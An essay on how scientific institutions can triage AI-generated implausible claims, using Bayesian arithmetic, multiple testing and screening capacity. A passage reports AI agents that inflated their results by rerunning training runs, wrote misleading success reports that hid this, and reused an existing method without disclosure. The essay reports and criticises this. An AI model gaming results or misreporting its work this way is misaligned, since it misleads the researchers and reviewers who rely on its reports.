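# How institutions should triage a flood of implausible AI-generated scientific claims

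## Who checks scientific claims, and what has changed

Scientific findings, proofs and inventions usually reach the public through an institution that decides whether to accept them. The main ones are patent offices, learned academies, journals and preprint servers, where researchers post papers before formal review. Here, a claim is any statement that someone submits to such an institution as a finding, proof or invention. An implausible claim is one that informed people thought very unlikely to be true before they saw the evidence, such as a claim to have built an engine that runs without fuel, or to have found a short proof of a conjecture that specialists have failed to prove for a century.

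No institution has enough experts to examine every claim closely, so each triages them, deciding which claims experts will examine, in what order, and which will get no expert attention. Patent offices and academies were doing this long before computers. Since language models, the AI systems that generate text, came into wide use around 2023, it has become very easy to produce a paper that looks serious, and some AI-generated claims, including a few very implausible ones, have turned out to be true.

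### What each institution grants

Triage can go wrong by letting through a wrong claim (a false acceptance) or turning away a right one (a false refusal). How much harm each error does depends on what the institution hands out.

A patent gives its holder the legal right to stop others from making, using or selling an invention, usually for twenty years from the filing date. If a patent office grants a patent on something that does not work, the holder can still threaten competitors with lawsuits and show investors a government document that seems to certify that the invention works. Someone else then has to pay lawyers to get the patent revoked. If the office wrongly refuses a patent, it denies the inventor a right they earned, and competitors may copy the invention without paying.

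An academy gives opinions, for example by publishing a report on a proposed remedy, awarding a prize, or advising a government. These opinions aren't binding, but people follow them because of who the members are. A mistaken endorsement weakens the academy's reputation, and a mistaken dismissal can put other researchers off a subject for years.

Publication in a journal adds a paper to the literature, the body of published work that other researchers cite and build on, but it doesn't guarantee that the paper is true. Reviewers for Transactions on Machine Learning Research (TMLR), for example, judge whether accurate and convincing evidence supports the paper's claims and whether some of the journal's readers would be interested, according to TMLR's *Acceptance Criteria*. Authors who claim too much can still get their paper accepted by narrowing its claims. A false acceptance misleads whoever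 builds on the paper until somebody notices and the editors retract it. A false refusal usually delays the authors by some months, because they can try another journal.

A bad paper on a preprint server wastes readers' time, but nobody has vouched for it and experienced readers know that. The largest server, arXiv, has long been the main way physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists share papers before review. Being refused by arXiv probably hurts more than being refused by any one journal, because a mathematician it turns away has nowhere comparable to go.

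### Peer review, desk rejection and moderation

In peer review, a journal or conference sends a paper to a few independent experts, who report on whether the work is sound and worth publishing. An editor or committee then makes the decision. The experts are almost always unpaid. Verma (2026) points out in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* that many are graduate students, postdoctoral researchers and junior professors.

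In a desk rejection, an editor rejects a paper without sending it to reviewers. This takes minutes, whereas peer review takes hours. Reiter (2026) argues in *desk rejection is an unfortunate necessity* that editors should reject a paper they still do not understand after ten to fifteen minutes, because unclear papers have little influence and are hard to review. Conferences were already using desk rejection to save labour before language models could write papers. In 2020 the organisers of NeurIPS, a large AI conference, had committee members skim submissions for papers that seemed bound to be rejected, and had more senior members cross-check the picks. Synced (2020) reported that authors complained the process was very noisy.

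Moderation is the lightest check. On arXiv, volunteers who know a field check whether each new submission is of scholarly interest and in the right category, but they do not try to establish whether it is correct. Thomas Dietterich, chair of arXiv's editorial advisory council, said in a statement quoted by Gault (2026) that these moderators are the server's main defence against bad papers, and that a fairly small group of authors takes up a disproportionate share of their time. As a result, other people's papers can wait days or weeks.

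### Why slow writing mattered

All of this worked because writing a credible paper was slow and hard, which kept some bad work from ever being submitted. To write a passable paper in number theory, an untrained person first had to learn the notation, the earlier results and the way number theorists argue, and someone who had learned all that was much less likely to submit something hopeless. People who skipped the learning misused terms or overlooked a standard objection on the first page, and an editor could spot this in minutes.

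Boboris (2026) writes in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, arXiv's statement on its new rules, that before AI there was an "easily discernible, practical limit" to how fast anyone could produce independent papers. Moderators only had to restrain the few people who went well above it.

The number of papers matters because authors and reviewers are mostly the same people. Suppose that each paper needs three reviews of five hours each, and that each researcher writes four papers a year alone. For reviewing to keep up, each researcher must spend sixty hours a year on it, or about a week and a half of work. If AI tools let everyone write two papers a month, that rises to 360 hours, or nine working weeks. These numbers are invented, but with any numbers the reviewing load would grow in proportion to output unless reviewing also got faster.

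Reviewing has not sped up nearly as much as writing, and AI prose tends to increase the expert time, money or computing needed to find out whether a claim holds. Anna Wexler, a medical ethicist who edits a bioethics journal, told Marketplace that AI gives articles a sheen while "the underlying argument isn't quite there" (*Academic journals are flooded with AI submissions*, 2026). Reiter thinks many, and perhaps most, papers written by language models are unclear because their paragraphs do not add up to a coherent account. On either view, the faults have moved from the sentences, where an editor finds them quickly, to the argument, where they take longer to find.

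### The rise in submissions

The best long series of figures comes from arXiv, which received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, according to Boboris. The monthly total grew by roughly 10% a year over the first eight years and roughly 40% a year over the next two. The September 2026 submissions also led to almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators, about one for every four or five submissions. Growth was fastest in the AI category, where submissions rose more than sixfold between September 2024 and September 2026, according to Avasthi (2026).

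Boboris says that AI tools are "helping drive" the increase, and reports that open repositories in general are receiving more submissions per author, as one would expect if the same people were writing faster. An article from Data & Society, a research institute, describes a graph by Paul Ginsparg, the physicist who founded arXiv, in which the server's rejection rate climbs from 2023 onwards. If the extra papers had been like the old ones, moderators would have kept rejecting about the same share. But stricter moderation would produce the same curve, so the graph is only suggestive evidence that the papers changed.

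Not all of the growth is junk. Avasthi argues that researchers who use AI tools and automated laboratories can now get from a question to a result in days, and that this is still human science because people choose the questions and judge the answers. She objects to arXiv's decision in October 2026 to cap each author's submissions, because she thinks it makes the amount of science entering the record depend on how many hours volunteer moderators have. She seems to be right about the bottleneck, whether or not the cap is a good policy.

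Conference submissions have grown too. According to Verma, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) received nearly 29,000 papers for its 2026 conference, about double the previous year's number, from 75,000 different authors. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 30,000 initial submissions, up from about 15,000. The higher figure probably includes abstracts whose authors never submitted a paper, since AAAI's programme chairs recalled being worried when the number of abstracts passed 30,000. The organisers removed papers that broke the submission rules and sent the remaining 22,977 to full review.

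AAAI recruited more than 28,000 committee members to review the papers, nearly three times as many as the year before. This kept the load on each reviewer bearable, but it also meant using less experienced reviewers and giving them tighter deadlines, which Biswas and colleagues describe as part of the strain on peer review. An organiser probably could not do this many more times, since tripling the committee again would take about 84,000 people, more than the number who wrote the papers.

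Later figures look worse, though they come from a weaker source, a social media post. The computer scientist Hiemstra (2026) wrote that ICLR, another AI conference, had 60,000 submissions for 2027. The post included another researcher's tally, in which that number exceeds the total for all the conference's previous years combined.

In late 2026 at least one journal ran out of reviewers. *Manuscript rejected for lack of reviewers* (Turner, 2026) reproduces the letter in which the editors refused a paper unread. They explained that submissions had increased dramatically over a few months, that their reviewing capacity had not kept pace, and that they could not consider the paper "at this time". Turner brings up AI, which the editors did not mention, and thinks the marginal cost of producing a serious-looking article is now "effectively zero". The refused manuscript surveyed how bioinformaticians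 package their software, a subject far removed from implausible claims. Turner had reviewed thirteen manuscripts for a single journal in the previous six months, while declining more requests than ever before. When capacity runs out and nobody has decided in advance what to drop, journals drop ordinary sound work along with everything else.

### Three kinds of AI-generated submission

People who complain about AI "slop" tend to group together papers that have little in common except that AI helped write them. The use of AI is not itself the objection, and arXiv allows it if authors disclose it and the research meets its standards. Papers can fall short in quite different ways, which call for different remedies.

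Some authors submit papers without checking them. CERN Courier (2026) lists the signs that arXiv counts as proof of this: references to papers that do not exist, and comments left behind by the language model, such as an instruction to fill in the real numbers. Such papers are easy to catch, because one search of a library catalogue shows that a reference is invented, and the searcher need not understand the subject. The central claim could still be right, but an author who submits a paper without reading it gives others no reason to read it.

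Other submissions are competent but trivial. arXiv has received more "thin papers of narrow scope", Gault reports, and more salami papers, in which researchers split one study into several articles. Review articles, which survey other people's work, used to be rare on arXiv and mostly good. AI has made them easy to mass-produce, and many of those that now arrive are little more than an annotated bibliography, according to arXiv's account in The Decoder. These papers may contain no errors. The harm comes from their number, and science loses very little when one is rejected by mistake.

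The claims considered here are bold ones with persuasive arguments behind them, such as a proof of a famous conjecture, an attack on a widely used cipher, or a new mechanism for a disease. Their references are real, their prose is fluent, and they would matter a great deal if true. Any mistake may be in a single step on page thirty, and perhaps only a few dozen specialists could find it, each needing days or weeks.

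The usual shortcuts do not help much with claims like these. One is to question the author. Nihar Shah, an editor-in-chief of TMLR, invited authors to discuss ten submissions that were heading for desk rejection, and most could not answer basic or technical questions about their own work. This is weak evidence about submissions in general, because it covers only ten papers that were already likely to be rejected. A more serious problem is that questioning tests whether the author understands the paper, which used to be a good guide to whether the paper was right. If an AI system found the argument, the person who submits it may understand none of it, and the argument may still be correct. Reiter's clarity rule has the same weakness, because after fifteen minutes a correct proof that is badly explained looks much like a wrong one.

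Most bold claims are wrong, as they were before AI. Famous problems attract many attempts and nearly all of them fail, so an editor could refuse every proof of a famous conjecture from an unknown sender without reading it and almost never turn away a correct one. That is no longer safe. In May 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that the mathematician Paul Erdős had posed in 1946, about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, as The Decoder reported that month in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...*. A rule of refusing such papers unread would have rejected it.

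Reading everything is also impossible. If one in a hundred of arXiv's submissions in September 2026 were a bold claim that would take a specialist a week to check, that month's submissions alone would require about 400 weeks of checking, nearly eight years of one person's work.

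## How much evidence an implausible claim needs

An institution that cannot read everything, and can no longer safely refuse bold claims unread, has to set an evidentiary bar, meaning how strong the evidence for a claim must be before the institution accepts it. Most scientists would agree that the bar should be higher for stranger claims, and many would quote the slogan that the astronomer Carl Sagan made famous, "extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence". The slogan doesn't specify how much evidence is enough, but we can calculate this using probability theory, and the amount is larger than most people expect.

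### From Hume to Sagan

In *Of Miracles* (1748), the philosopher David Hume asked whether people should believe reports of miracles. He argued that people trust witnesses only because they have found that reports usually match the facts. When a witness describes something that contradicts everything else people have seen, they have to weigh their experience of witnesses being right against their experience of how the world works, and a wise man "proportions his belief to the evidence". Hume concluded that testimony can establish a miracle only if it would be even more miraculous for the testimony to be false. If someone tells him that a dead man came back to life, he asks whether this is more likely than the speaker lying or being mistaken, and believes whichever is more likely.

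Hume knew that a person could follow this rule and still be wrong. His example is an Indian prince who refused to believe the first reports of frost. Hume thought the prince "reasoned justly", because frost was so unlike anything the prince had experienced that he was entitled to require very strong testimony.

Hume's arithmetic was crude, since he proposed subtracting the smaller number of observations from the larger. In the early nineteenth century the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace did the calculation properly in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities*. In his example, someone draws one ball from an urn that holds 999 black balls and one white ball, and a witness who tells the truth nine times in ten announces that the ball was white. The probability that it was white is just under 1%, even though the witness is right 90% of the time. If the draw were repeated ten thousand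 times, white would come up about ten times, and the witness would report it truthfully about nine times. Black would come up about 9,990 times, and the witness would falsely announce white in about 999 of them. So only about 9 of every 1,008 announcements of a white ball would be true.

A low starting probability does not by itself make a report probably false. It also matters how easily the same report could have come about if it were false. Laplace gave another example, an urn with a thousand numbered tickets, from which the same witness reports that number 79 was drawn. That was a one-in-a-thousand event too, yet the report is 90% likely to be true. A witness who lies about the tickets has 999 wrong numbers to choose from and would rarely pick 79, whereas one who lies about a black ball can only say "white". If the witness has bet on 79 and names it in one of every nine lies, the probability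 falls from 90% to 7.5%.

Sagan's wording came much later. Deming (2016), in *Do Extraordinary Claims Require Extraordinary Evidence?*, traces its popularity to Sagan's 1979 book *Broca's Brain*. A post on a linguists' mailing list, *extraordinary claims extraordinary evidence*, gives an earlier use by Sagan in the Washington Post in December 1977. The sociologist Marcello Truzzi had already demanded "extraordinary proof" in 1975, and later said he had coined the phrase by condensing Hume and Laplace. Deming complains that Sagan never defined "extraordinary". Truzzi defined it as "unexpected", which leaves open whose expectations count.

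### The calculation

Bayes's rule, which takes its name from the eighteenth-century English minister Thomas Bayes, supplies the missing definitions. In its most convenient form it reads:

posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

The prior is the probability someone gives a claim before examining the evidence. Odds are another way of writing a probability. For example, a claim with a 1 in 10,000 chance of being true has odds of 1 to 9,999. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. The posterior odds are the odds after taking the evidence into account.

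The rule follows from the definition of conditional probability. The probability that the claim is true given the evidence equals the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, times the prior, divided by the overall probability of the evidence. The probability that the claim is false has the same form, using the probability of the evidence if the claim is false and the prior probability that it is false. Dividing the first by the second cancels the overall probability of the evidence and leaves the formula above. In Laplace's white ball example, the witness is nine times as likely to say "white" when the ball is white as when it is black, so the likelihood ratio is 9. Multiplying this by the prior odds of 1 to 999 gives odds of 9 to 999, or a probability of 9 in 1,008.

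An extraordinary claim has a very low prior, and extraordinary evidence has a very high likelihood ratio. Suppose an editor gives a claim a prior of 1 in 10,000 and wants to be 90% sure before accepting it. Being 90% sure means odds of 9 to 1, so the evidence needs a likelihood ratio of 9 × 9,999, or about 90,000.

An ordinary good experiment provides much less evidence than this. Researchers often design studies with 80% power, which is the chance of detecting an effect that exists, and a 5% false-positive rate, which is the chance of a positive result when there is no effect. A positive result from such a study is 80/5 = 16 times as likely if the effect is real as if it is not. The table shows what happens when several independent studies like this all come out positive.

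| Positive studies | Combined likelihood ratio | Probability that the claim is true |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.01% |
| 1 | 16 | 0.16% |
| 2 | 256 | 2.5% |
| 3 | 4,096 | 29% |
| 4 | 65,536 | 87% |
| 5 | 1,048,576 | 99% |

Four positive studies do not quite raise the claim's probability to 90%, so the editor needs five. After one positive study, which is often all a journal asks for, the claim is still about 600 times more likely to be false than true. A negative result from one of these studies multiplies the odds by 20/95, or about 0.21, so two negative results more than cancel one positive result.

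The multiplication is valid only if the studies are independent, meaning that a mistake in one doesn't make mistakes in the others more likely. Five papers from one laboratory with a badly calibrated instrument provide little more evidence than one.

### When a good paper stops counting

Editors usually see a single manuscript rather than several independent studies. As long as credible papers were hard to write, the quality of the manuscript was also evidence for its claim. Hume included how witnesses deliver their testimony among the grounds for doubting them.

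As an invented example, suppose that 80% of correct claims used to arrive in competent-looking papers, but only 4% of wrong ones did. A competent-looking paper then had a likelihood ratio of 20, so presentation alone raised a claim with a prior of 1 in 100 to about 17%, which probably justified a closer look. If AI tools let 70% of wrong claims arrive in papers that look just as good, the ratio drops to 80/70, or about 1.14, and the same claim stays at about 1%. The paper is no worse than before, but an editor learns almost nothing from its quality about whether the claim is correct.

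*Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) provides the best large-scale evidence that this is happening. The researchers collected 2.1 million preprints posted between January 2018 and June 2024 on arXiv, on the biology server bioRxiv and on SSRN, which covers social science and law. To detect AI use, they had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before 2023, compared the word patterns of the two versions, and looked for the GPT-3.5 pattern in later papers. Authors who started using language models then posted about 36% more papers on arXiv, 53% more on bioRxiv and 60% more on SSRN than similar authors who had not.

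They then tested whether writing still tracked quality. They measured the complexity of the writing with the Flesch score, a formula based on sentence length and syllables per word, which they reversed so that higher meant more complex. They measured quality by whether a preprint from 2023 or later had reached a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024. More complex writing went with a better chance of publication among papers without signs of AI use, but a worse chance among AI-assisted papers. The same reversal appeared in referees' scores for all 7,243 submissions to the 2024 ICLR conference.

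So the signal had reversed for AI-assisted papers, and an editor who knew that a paper was AI-assisted could have treated elaborate prose as mild evidence against it. For an editor who did not know, elaborate prose would have been close to useless as a signal, because it was a bad sign in AI-assisted papers and a good sign in the rest.

The study uses long words and sentences as a rough measure of polish, and publication as a rough measure of merit. Referees may have marked papers down because the prose sounded like AI, regardless of the quality of the research. The detector was used only on abstracts and would have missed authors who edited the AI's text heavily. The authors acknowledge that they have not shown cause and effect. Their data also end before reasoning models arrived, so they cover much weaker tools, and the main effect has probably grown since.

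A misleading account of results is a different problem from elaborate prose. Owen and Bye (2026) provide evidence on it in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, which reports a small but detailed test by the research group Epoch AI. They gave two AI agents, running on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 3,000 hours of GPU time each and no internet access, and asked each to invent a new technique for the later stages of training a language model. They compared the results with SDPO, a recent technique by human researchers that neither model had seen. Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, and 15% after Owen and Bye accounted for its much slower training. Fable 5's method did not improve performance at all.

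Both agents still wrote the work up as a success. They described their mechanisms in detail, though these did little, and barely acknowledged the existing methods they had borrowed from. Owen and Bye say that the write-ups were not directly untrue but left out the facts that would have changed a reader's mind, and the researchers had to check every result themselves. One task and two models are too few to estimate how often papers mislead, but this case shows that a failed project can produce a detailed, technically literate report as readily as a successful one. When that is common, a detailed report has a likelihood ratio near 1.

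### Counting the attempts

Both agents had inflated their scores by repeating nearly identical training runs, which let chance variation make a useless method look better. Their transcripts showed that they knew this. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of the model from partway through training). It mentioned the reruns in its write-up only in passing and only for some of the measurements, and Sol did not mention them in its write-up at all.

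Statisticians call the underlying problem multiple testing. Suppose a researcher tests twenty drugs, none of which works, using a test with a 5% false-positive rate. The chance that all twenty come out negative is 0.95^20, or about 36%, so there is a 64% chance that at least one useless drug looks effective. If the researcher publishes only that result, readers see a single study with a 5% false-positive rate and cannot know about the other nineteen.

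The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted false-positive rate by the number of tests. With twenty drugs, each must meet a threshold of 0.25% instead of 5%, which brings the chance of any false positive back to just under 5%. Keeping 80% power at the stricter threshold requires nearly twice as many patients per drug.

Multiple testing also greatly reduces the likelihood ratio. Suppose someone tests one claim twenty times and reports only that a test came out positive. At least one positive result is nearly certain if the claim is true, but there is also a 64% chance of one if it is false. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 1.6, compared with 16 for a single test. At that ratio, the editor with a prior of 1 in 10,000 would need about 25 such reports instead of five.

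Some fields make this correction by convention. Particle physicists generally announce a discovery only at five sigma, meaning that random fluctuation alone would produce so strong a signal about once in 3.5 million tries. They search a wide range of energies for small bumps, and each place they look is another chance for a fluctuation to resemble a new particle. Geneticists who scan the whole genome for variants linked to a disease require a false-positive probability below 5 in 100 million, which is the usual 5% divided by a million, roughly the number of independent common variants that such a scan tests. Earlier studies tested a few favourite genes at looser thresholds, and later work failed to confirm many of the links they reported.

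These thresholds protect only against chance. In 2011 the OPERA experiment in Italy reported neutrinos that seemed to travel faster than light, with a significance of about six sigma. The team later traced the result largely to a badly connected optical cable. If one experiment in a hundred has a fault that produces a false positive, no single experiment can supply a likelihood ratio much above 100, however unlikely a chance fluctuation is.

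Geneticists know roughly how many tests a genome scan involves, but often nobody knows how many attempts lie behind an AI-generated claim. An agent may try hundreds of analyses overnight, and thousands of people may put the same famous problem to the same model and submit only the answers that look convincing. An editor who receives one of those answers cannot correct for the number of attempts, because the others are in other people's chat histories. Requiring authors to disclose their own runs helps if they comply, but it doesn't reveal other people's attempts. Testing the claim on new data works better, because once the claim is fixed in writing, the new experiment counts as a single attempt. This is a strong reason to value replication by someone else.

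Mathematics avoids the problem in principle, since a valid proof is valid no matter how many failed attempts came before it. In practice, referees can miss errors. If a referee overlooks the fatal error in one wrong proof out of fifty, and a system produces two hundred wrong proofs of the same conjecture, about four will pass.

### How journals set the bar

Editors demand more of implausible claims case by case, and no journal asks them for a likelihood ratio. They may ask for more controls, recruit extra referees, or print a paper with a warning beside it. In 1974, *Nature* printed a report from the Stanford Research Institute on Uri Geller, a performer who claimed psychic powers. According to Time's *New Flap Over Uri*, an accompanying editorial called the report "weak in design and presentation". The editors explained that they published it because it came from two qualified scientists,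 had the backing of a major institute, and covered a subject they considered worth investigating. Of these reasons, only the scientists' qualifications have much to do with whether the claim was true.

The best-known case came fourteen years later, when *Nature* published *Human basophil degranulation triggered by very dilute antiserum against IgE* (1988), by Jacques Benveniste of the French medical research institute INSERM and his team. Basophils are white blood cells that release histamine when they meet a certain antibody. Benveniste's team reported that the cells still reacted to antibody diluted by factors of up to 10 to the power of 120, with 40 to 60% of the cells responding at the peaks. A test tube of antibody solution contains far fewer than 10 to the power of 24 antibody molecules, so none should have been left at the highest dilutions. If the finding was right, water retained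 the effect of a substance no longer in it, as homeopaths believe.

The Skeptic's *Is there antibody there?* reports that *Nature*'s editor, John Maddox, set two conditions for publishing Benveniste's paper. Other laboratories had to confirm the results, and Benveniste had to let a team chosen by the journal examine the technique in practice. By The Skeptic's count, six laboratories in four countries repeated the experiments, and all confirmed the effect. *Nature* then printed the paper in June 1988 with a note, quoted in Wikipedia's *Jacques Benveniste*, that there was "no physical basis for such an activity" and that independent investigators would observe repetitions of the experiments.

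Maddox went to Paris with James Randi, a stage magician who exposed faith healers and spoon benders, and Walter Stewart, who investigated scientific fraud at the US National Institutes of Health. They read the laboratory's records and watched seven repetitions of the experiment. The effect appeared while the people counting the cells knew which tubes had held antibody and disappeared once the investigators hid this from them. About four weeks after the original paper, *Nature* published their conclusion that the effect was not reproducible in the ordinary sense of the word. Time's *The Water That Lost Its Memory* adds that they did not allege fraud. They found that the laboratory had made no substantial effort to rule out systematic error, including observer bias. They also objected that a French supplier of homeopathic medicines had paid the salaries of two of Benveniste's colleagues, and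 admitted that the same firm had paid their own hotel bill. Benveniste called the investigation a "masquerade".

If the six confirmations had been independent studies, each with a likelihood ratio of 16, their combined likelihood ratio would have been almost 17 million, and a reader who started with odds of one in a million should have ended up 94% sure that the effect was real. But the laboratories followed the same procedure, in collaboration with the group that had devised it. If a procedure like this had even a one in twenty chance of misleading everyone who used it, the combined likelihood ratio was at most 20. The claim met *Nature*'s demanding standard because the journal counted laboratories when it needed to count the independent ways the results could be wrong. Blind counting, which takes few resources, settled the question.

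The strictest check was also oddly timed, coming only after publication. According to Garfield's *Contrary to Nature?*, the accompanying editorial said one purpose of printing the paper was to provide an authentic account of the work, especially for people in France. But Time reported that the journal was still troubled by criticism that publishing had lent the claim credence. A visit before publication would have avoided most of that criticism. Even so, examining this one paper took an editor, a magician and a fraud investigator, and no journal has the people to do that often.

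### Do priors only encode prejudice?

Deming thinks that reviewers mostly use Sagan's slogan to protect orthodoxy. His main example is the hypothesis that a comet or asteroid caused a sudden cooling of the climate about 12,900 years ago. Its proponents had found glass spherules, raised levels of iridium and traces of large fires in sediments of the right age, but critics still dismissed it as an extraordinary claim. Specialists continue to dispute the hypothesis and some of this evidence. If "extraordinary" just means "not what people in my field believe", then a low prior only expresses the field's prejudice as a number. The shift that Kusumegi and colleagues describe may make this worse, because they expect editors who can no longer judge papers by their writing to rely more on authors' pedigrees and institutions.

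Deming proposes calling a claim extraordinary only if a mass of existing evidence, gathered under exactly the same conditions, directly contradicts it. The claim that a stone hung in the air qualifies, because people have watched a great many stones fall. Cold fusion, the production of nuclear energy in a tabletop apparatus, does not, because nobody had run that experiment before. On his view, if any condition differs from the earlier trials, one success counts as one result in favour and none against.

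Deming's rule is much too permissive, because existing knowledge bears on new cases even when nobody has tried them. Physicists doubted cold fusion in part because fusion at the reported rate should have given off enough neutrons to endanger the people in the room. The rule also adopts Hume's weakest idea, that we weigh evidence by counting observations and subtracting. Nearly every AI-generated claim is new in some detail, so hardly any would count as extraordinary under it.

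The better reply to the objection that priors are prejudice is that editors cannot avoid having them. An editor who rejects a paper in ten minutes has used a prior, and can only choose whether to state it. If the editor writes down "1 in 10,000", colleagues can compare that figure with the record of similar submissions and correct it. Strong evidence also outweighs honest disagreement about priors. If one editor starts at 1 in 100 and another at 1 in a million, evidence with a likelihood ratio of 100 million leaves both at least 99% sure that the claim is true.

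That reply works only if someone collects the evidence, so the objection keeps some of its force. No evidence can raise a prior of zero, because zero times anything is zero. A very low prior can have the same effect in practice if it stops experts and laboratories from checking the claim. Hume's prince was entitled to doubt the frost, but he would have been foolish to refuse a trip north. Laplace made the same distinction when he called it "unphilosophical" to deny phenomena merely because nobody can yet explain them, and asked for more scrupulous examination of the stranger ones. Even Sagan wrote that "the extraordinary should certainly be pursued". They all support a high bar for accepting a claim, but not for investigating it. Whether to investigate depends on other things, such as how much work a check takes and how much the answer would matter.

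### Which track record applies to a new AI system?

If priors should come from track records, somebody has to choose which record to use. Any one case belongs to many groups with different success rates, which philosophers call the reference-class problem. For example, an editor might receive a proof of a famous conjecture from an unknown sender, written by an AI model released last month. Perhaps 1 in 10,000 proofs of famous conjectures from unknown senders has been right, compared with 1 in 100 AI-written proofs that reach the journal and 1 in 10 of the previous model's proofs on problems of similar difficulty. These figures are invented, but the spread is realistic. To be 90% confident that the proof is right, the editor would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 90,000, 900 or 80, depending on the group chosen.

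AI makes an old problem worse because the records go out of date so quickly. Developers released newer models after Epoch AI built its test but before Owen and Bye published, and those models had probably been trained on the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra then got the best score by partly reimplementing SDPO without disclosing it. Even a careful measurement of one model is a poor guide to its successor, and journals will be receiving the successor's claims.

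Still, an editor often doesn't need to know which of the three records applies. A claim passes on all of them if its evidence has a likelihood ratio above 90,000, and fails on all of them if the ratio is 20. The choice of record matters only in between. Editors therefore have good reason to prefer evidence that a wrong claim would almost never produce, whoever or whatever wrote it, over evidence whose value depends on knowing the source.

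For the claims in between, an institution can build its own record by picking forty submissions from a given system at random and having experts check them properly. If four are right, the system's rate of correct submissions is probably between 3% and 24%. That is imprecise, but far better than not knowing whether the rate is closer to 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 10. If none is right, the rate is probably below about 8%. The sample has to come from actual submissions, because developers choose the problems and write the prompts for their own tests, while a journal receives whatever the public found convincing enough to send.

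Forty proper checks take time, so editors have no sample to consult in the weeks after a release. A cautious editor will use the lowest plausible prior and ask for the strongest evidence. This protects the journal from a persuasive new system that is usually wrong. But when a new system is much better than its predecessors, their track record is most misleading, and its correct claims still need the strongest evidence.

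## When there are more claims than anyone can check

An editor who demands strong evidence for a claim still has to examine that evidence, which takes time away from other claims. An editor who receives forty claims a year can judge each on its merits, but with forty thousand, most of the job is deciding which claims to look at. A policy that makes sense for any single claim can fail badly when the editor applies it to all of them.

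### Capacity and backlog

Finding out whether a claim holds takes expert time, money or computing. An institution's capacity is the number of full checks it can finish in a given period. A hypothetical academy has experts who can spend 10,000 hours a month on checking. A full check takes 20 hours, so the academy's capacity is 500 checks a month. It receives 10,000 claims a month, of which 100 are sound, meaning that a full check would confirm them.

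The rate of one sound claim in a hundred is hypothetical but plausible. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in mathematics, describes a project in which an AI system and then human experts went through 700 of Erdős's problems that a database listed as open. They found five apparently new solutions, plus eight that mathematicians had already published. *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) reports that the maintainers of cURL, a widely used program for transferring data, found in 2025 that only about 5% of the security flaws reported to them were real. AI had produced about a fifth of those reports, so AI alone does not explain why the other 95% were false.

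If the academy promises to check every claim in order of arrival, it falls behind by 9,500 claims a month. After a year 114,000 claims are waiting, and anyone who submits that day will get an answer in 19 years. The backlog grows for as long as claims arrive faster than experts can check them.

An institution that can check only slightly more claims than it receives can still build up a long backlog. In the simplest textbook model of a queue, with one checker, random arrivals and random checking times, a checker who is busy 90% of the time has nine claims on hand on average. If submissions rise by a tenth, the checker is busy 99% of the time and has 99 on hand.

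*Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (You, Cao and Gurevych, 2026) defines verification pressure as the number of claims times the hours needed to check one, divided by the checking hours available. For the academy, this is 10,000 claims × 20 hours / 10,000 hours, or 20. When the pressure is above 1, the share of claims reviewers can check is one divided by the pressure, which here is 5%. The formula also adjusts for inconclusive checks, so 20 hours of work that settles a question only half as well as a conclusive check would counts as 40 hours.

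Rather than let a queue grow to 19 years, many institutions spread their experts more thinly. If researchers produce *k* times as many manuscripts and reviewing capacity stays fixed, the checking time per manuscript falls to about 1/*k* of what it was, according to *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research* (2026). The academy could give every claim one hour, or six minutes if submissions rose to 100,000, but an hour of a 20-hour check usually doesn't settle anything. For the 2026 ICLR conference, about 18,000 reviewers wrote about 76,000 reviews in roughly two weeks, according to *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (2026). Investigators who later examined 300 of the submissions found invented references in at least 50, and three to five experts had reviewed each of those papers without noticing.

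Reviewing capacity does not seem to be rising with submissions. Elsevier received about 20% more articles in 2025 than in 2024, and Springer Nature over 30% more, according to company figures in Achim (2026), *The Verification Bottleneck*. Achim also cites eight years of data from a large submission system. Editors there came to send out more than twice as many invitations to review, but researchers accepted only 22% of them in 2024, compared with 43% in 2018. If invitations only slightly more than doubled over those years, the number accepted barely changed.

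### What a screen can do

A screen is a quick test that decides which claims get a full check. Examples include an editor's ten-minute read and software that looks for invented references. A screen's accuracy has two measures. Sensitivity is the share of sound claims that pass, and specificity is the share of unsound claims that fail.

Suppose the academy's screen has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. It will pass 80 of the 100 sound claims and 990 of the 9,900 unsound ones, leaving 1,070 claims for 500 checks. Experts who check 500 of these at random will find about 37 sound claims, compared with 5 without the screen. Passing multiplies the odds that a claim is sound by 8 (the likelihood ratio, 80%/10%), which is very useful for a test that takes minutes.

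Now suppose that AI tools raise submissions to 100,000 a month and that all the extra claims are unsound. The screen still passes 80 sound claims, but it also passes 9,990 unsound ones, so the academy finds about 4 sound claims in its 500 checks. That is 33 fewer each month than before, even though the screen is just as accurate and people submit just as many sound claims.

Raising the sensitivity to 100% would hardly help, since the academy would find 5 sound claims instead of 4. Specificity matters much more. The academy could get back to finding 37 if the screen's specificity were about 99%. To check every claim that passes, and so find all 80 sound ones among them, the academy could let through only 420 of the 99,900 unsound claims. The screen's error rate on unsound claims would have to fall from 10% to about 0.4%, which is a specificity of about 99.6%. If submissions rose tenfold again,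 the error rate would have to fall by at least another factor of ten.

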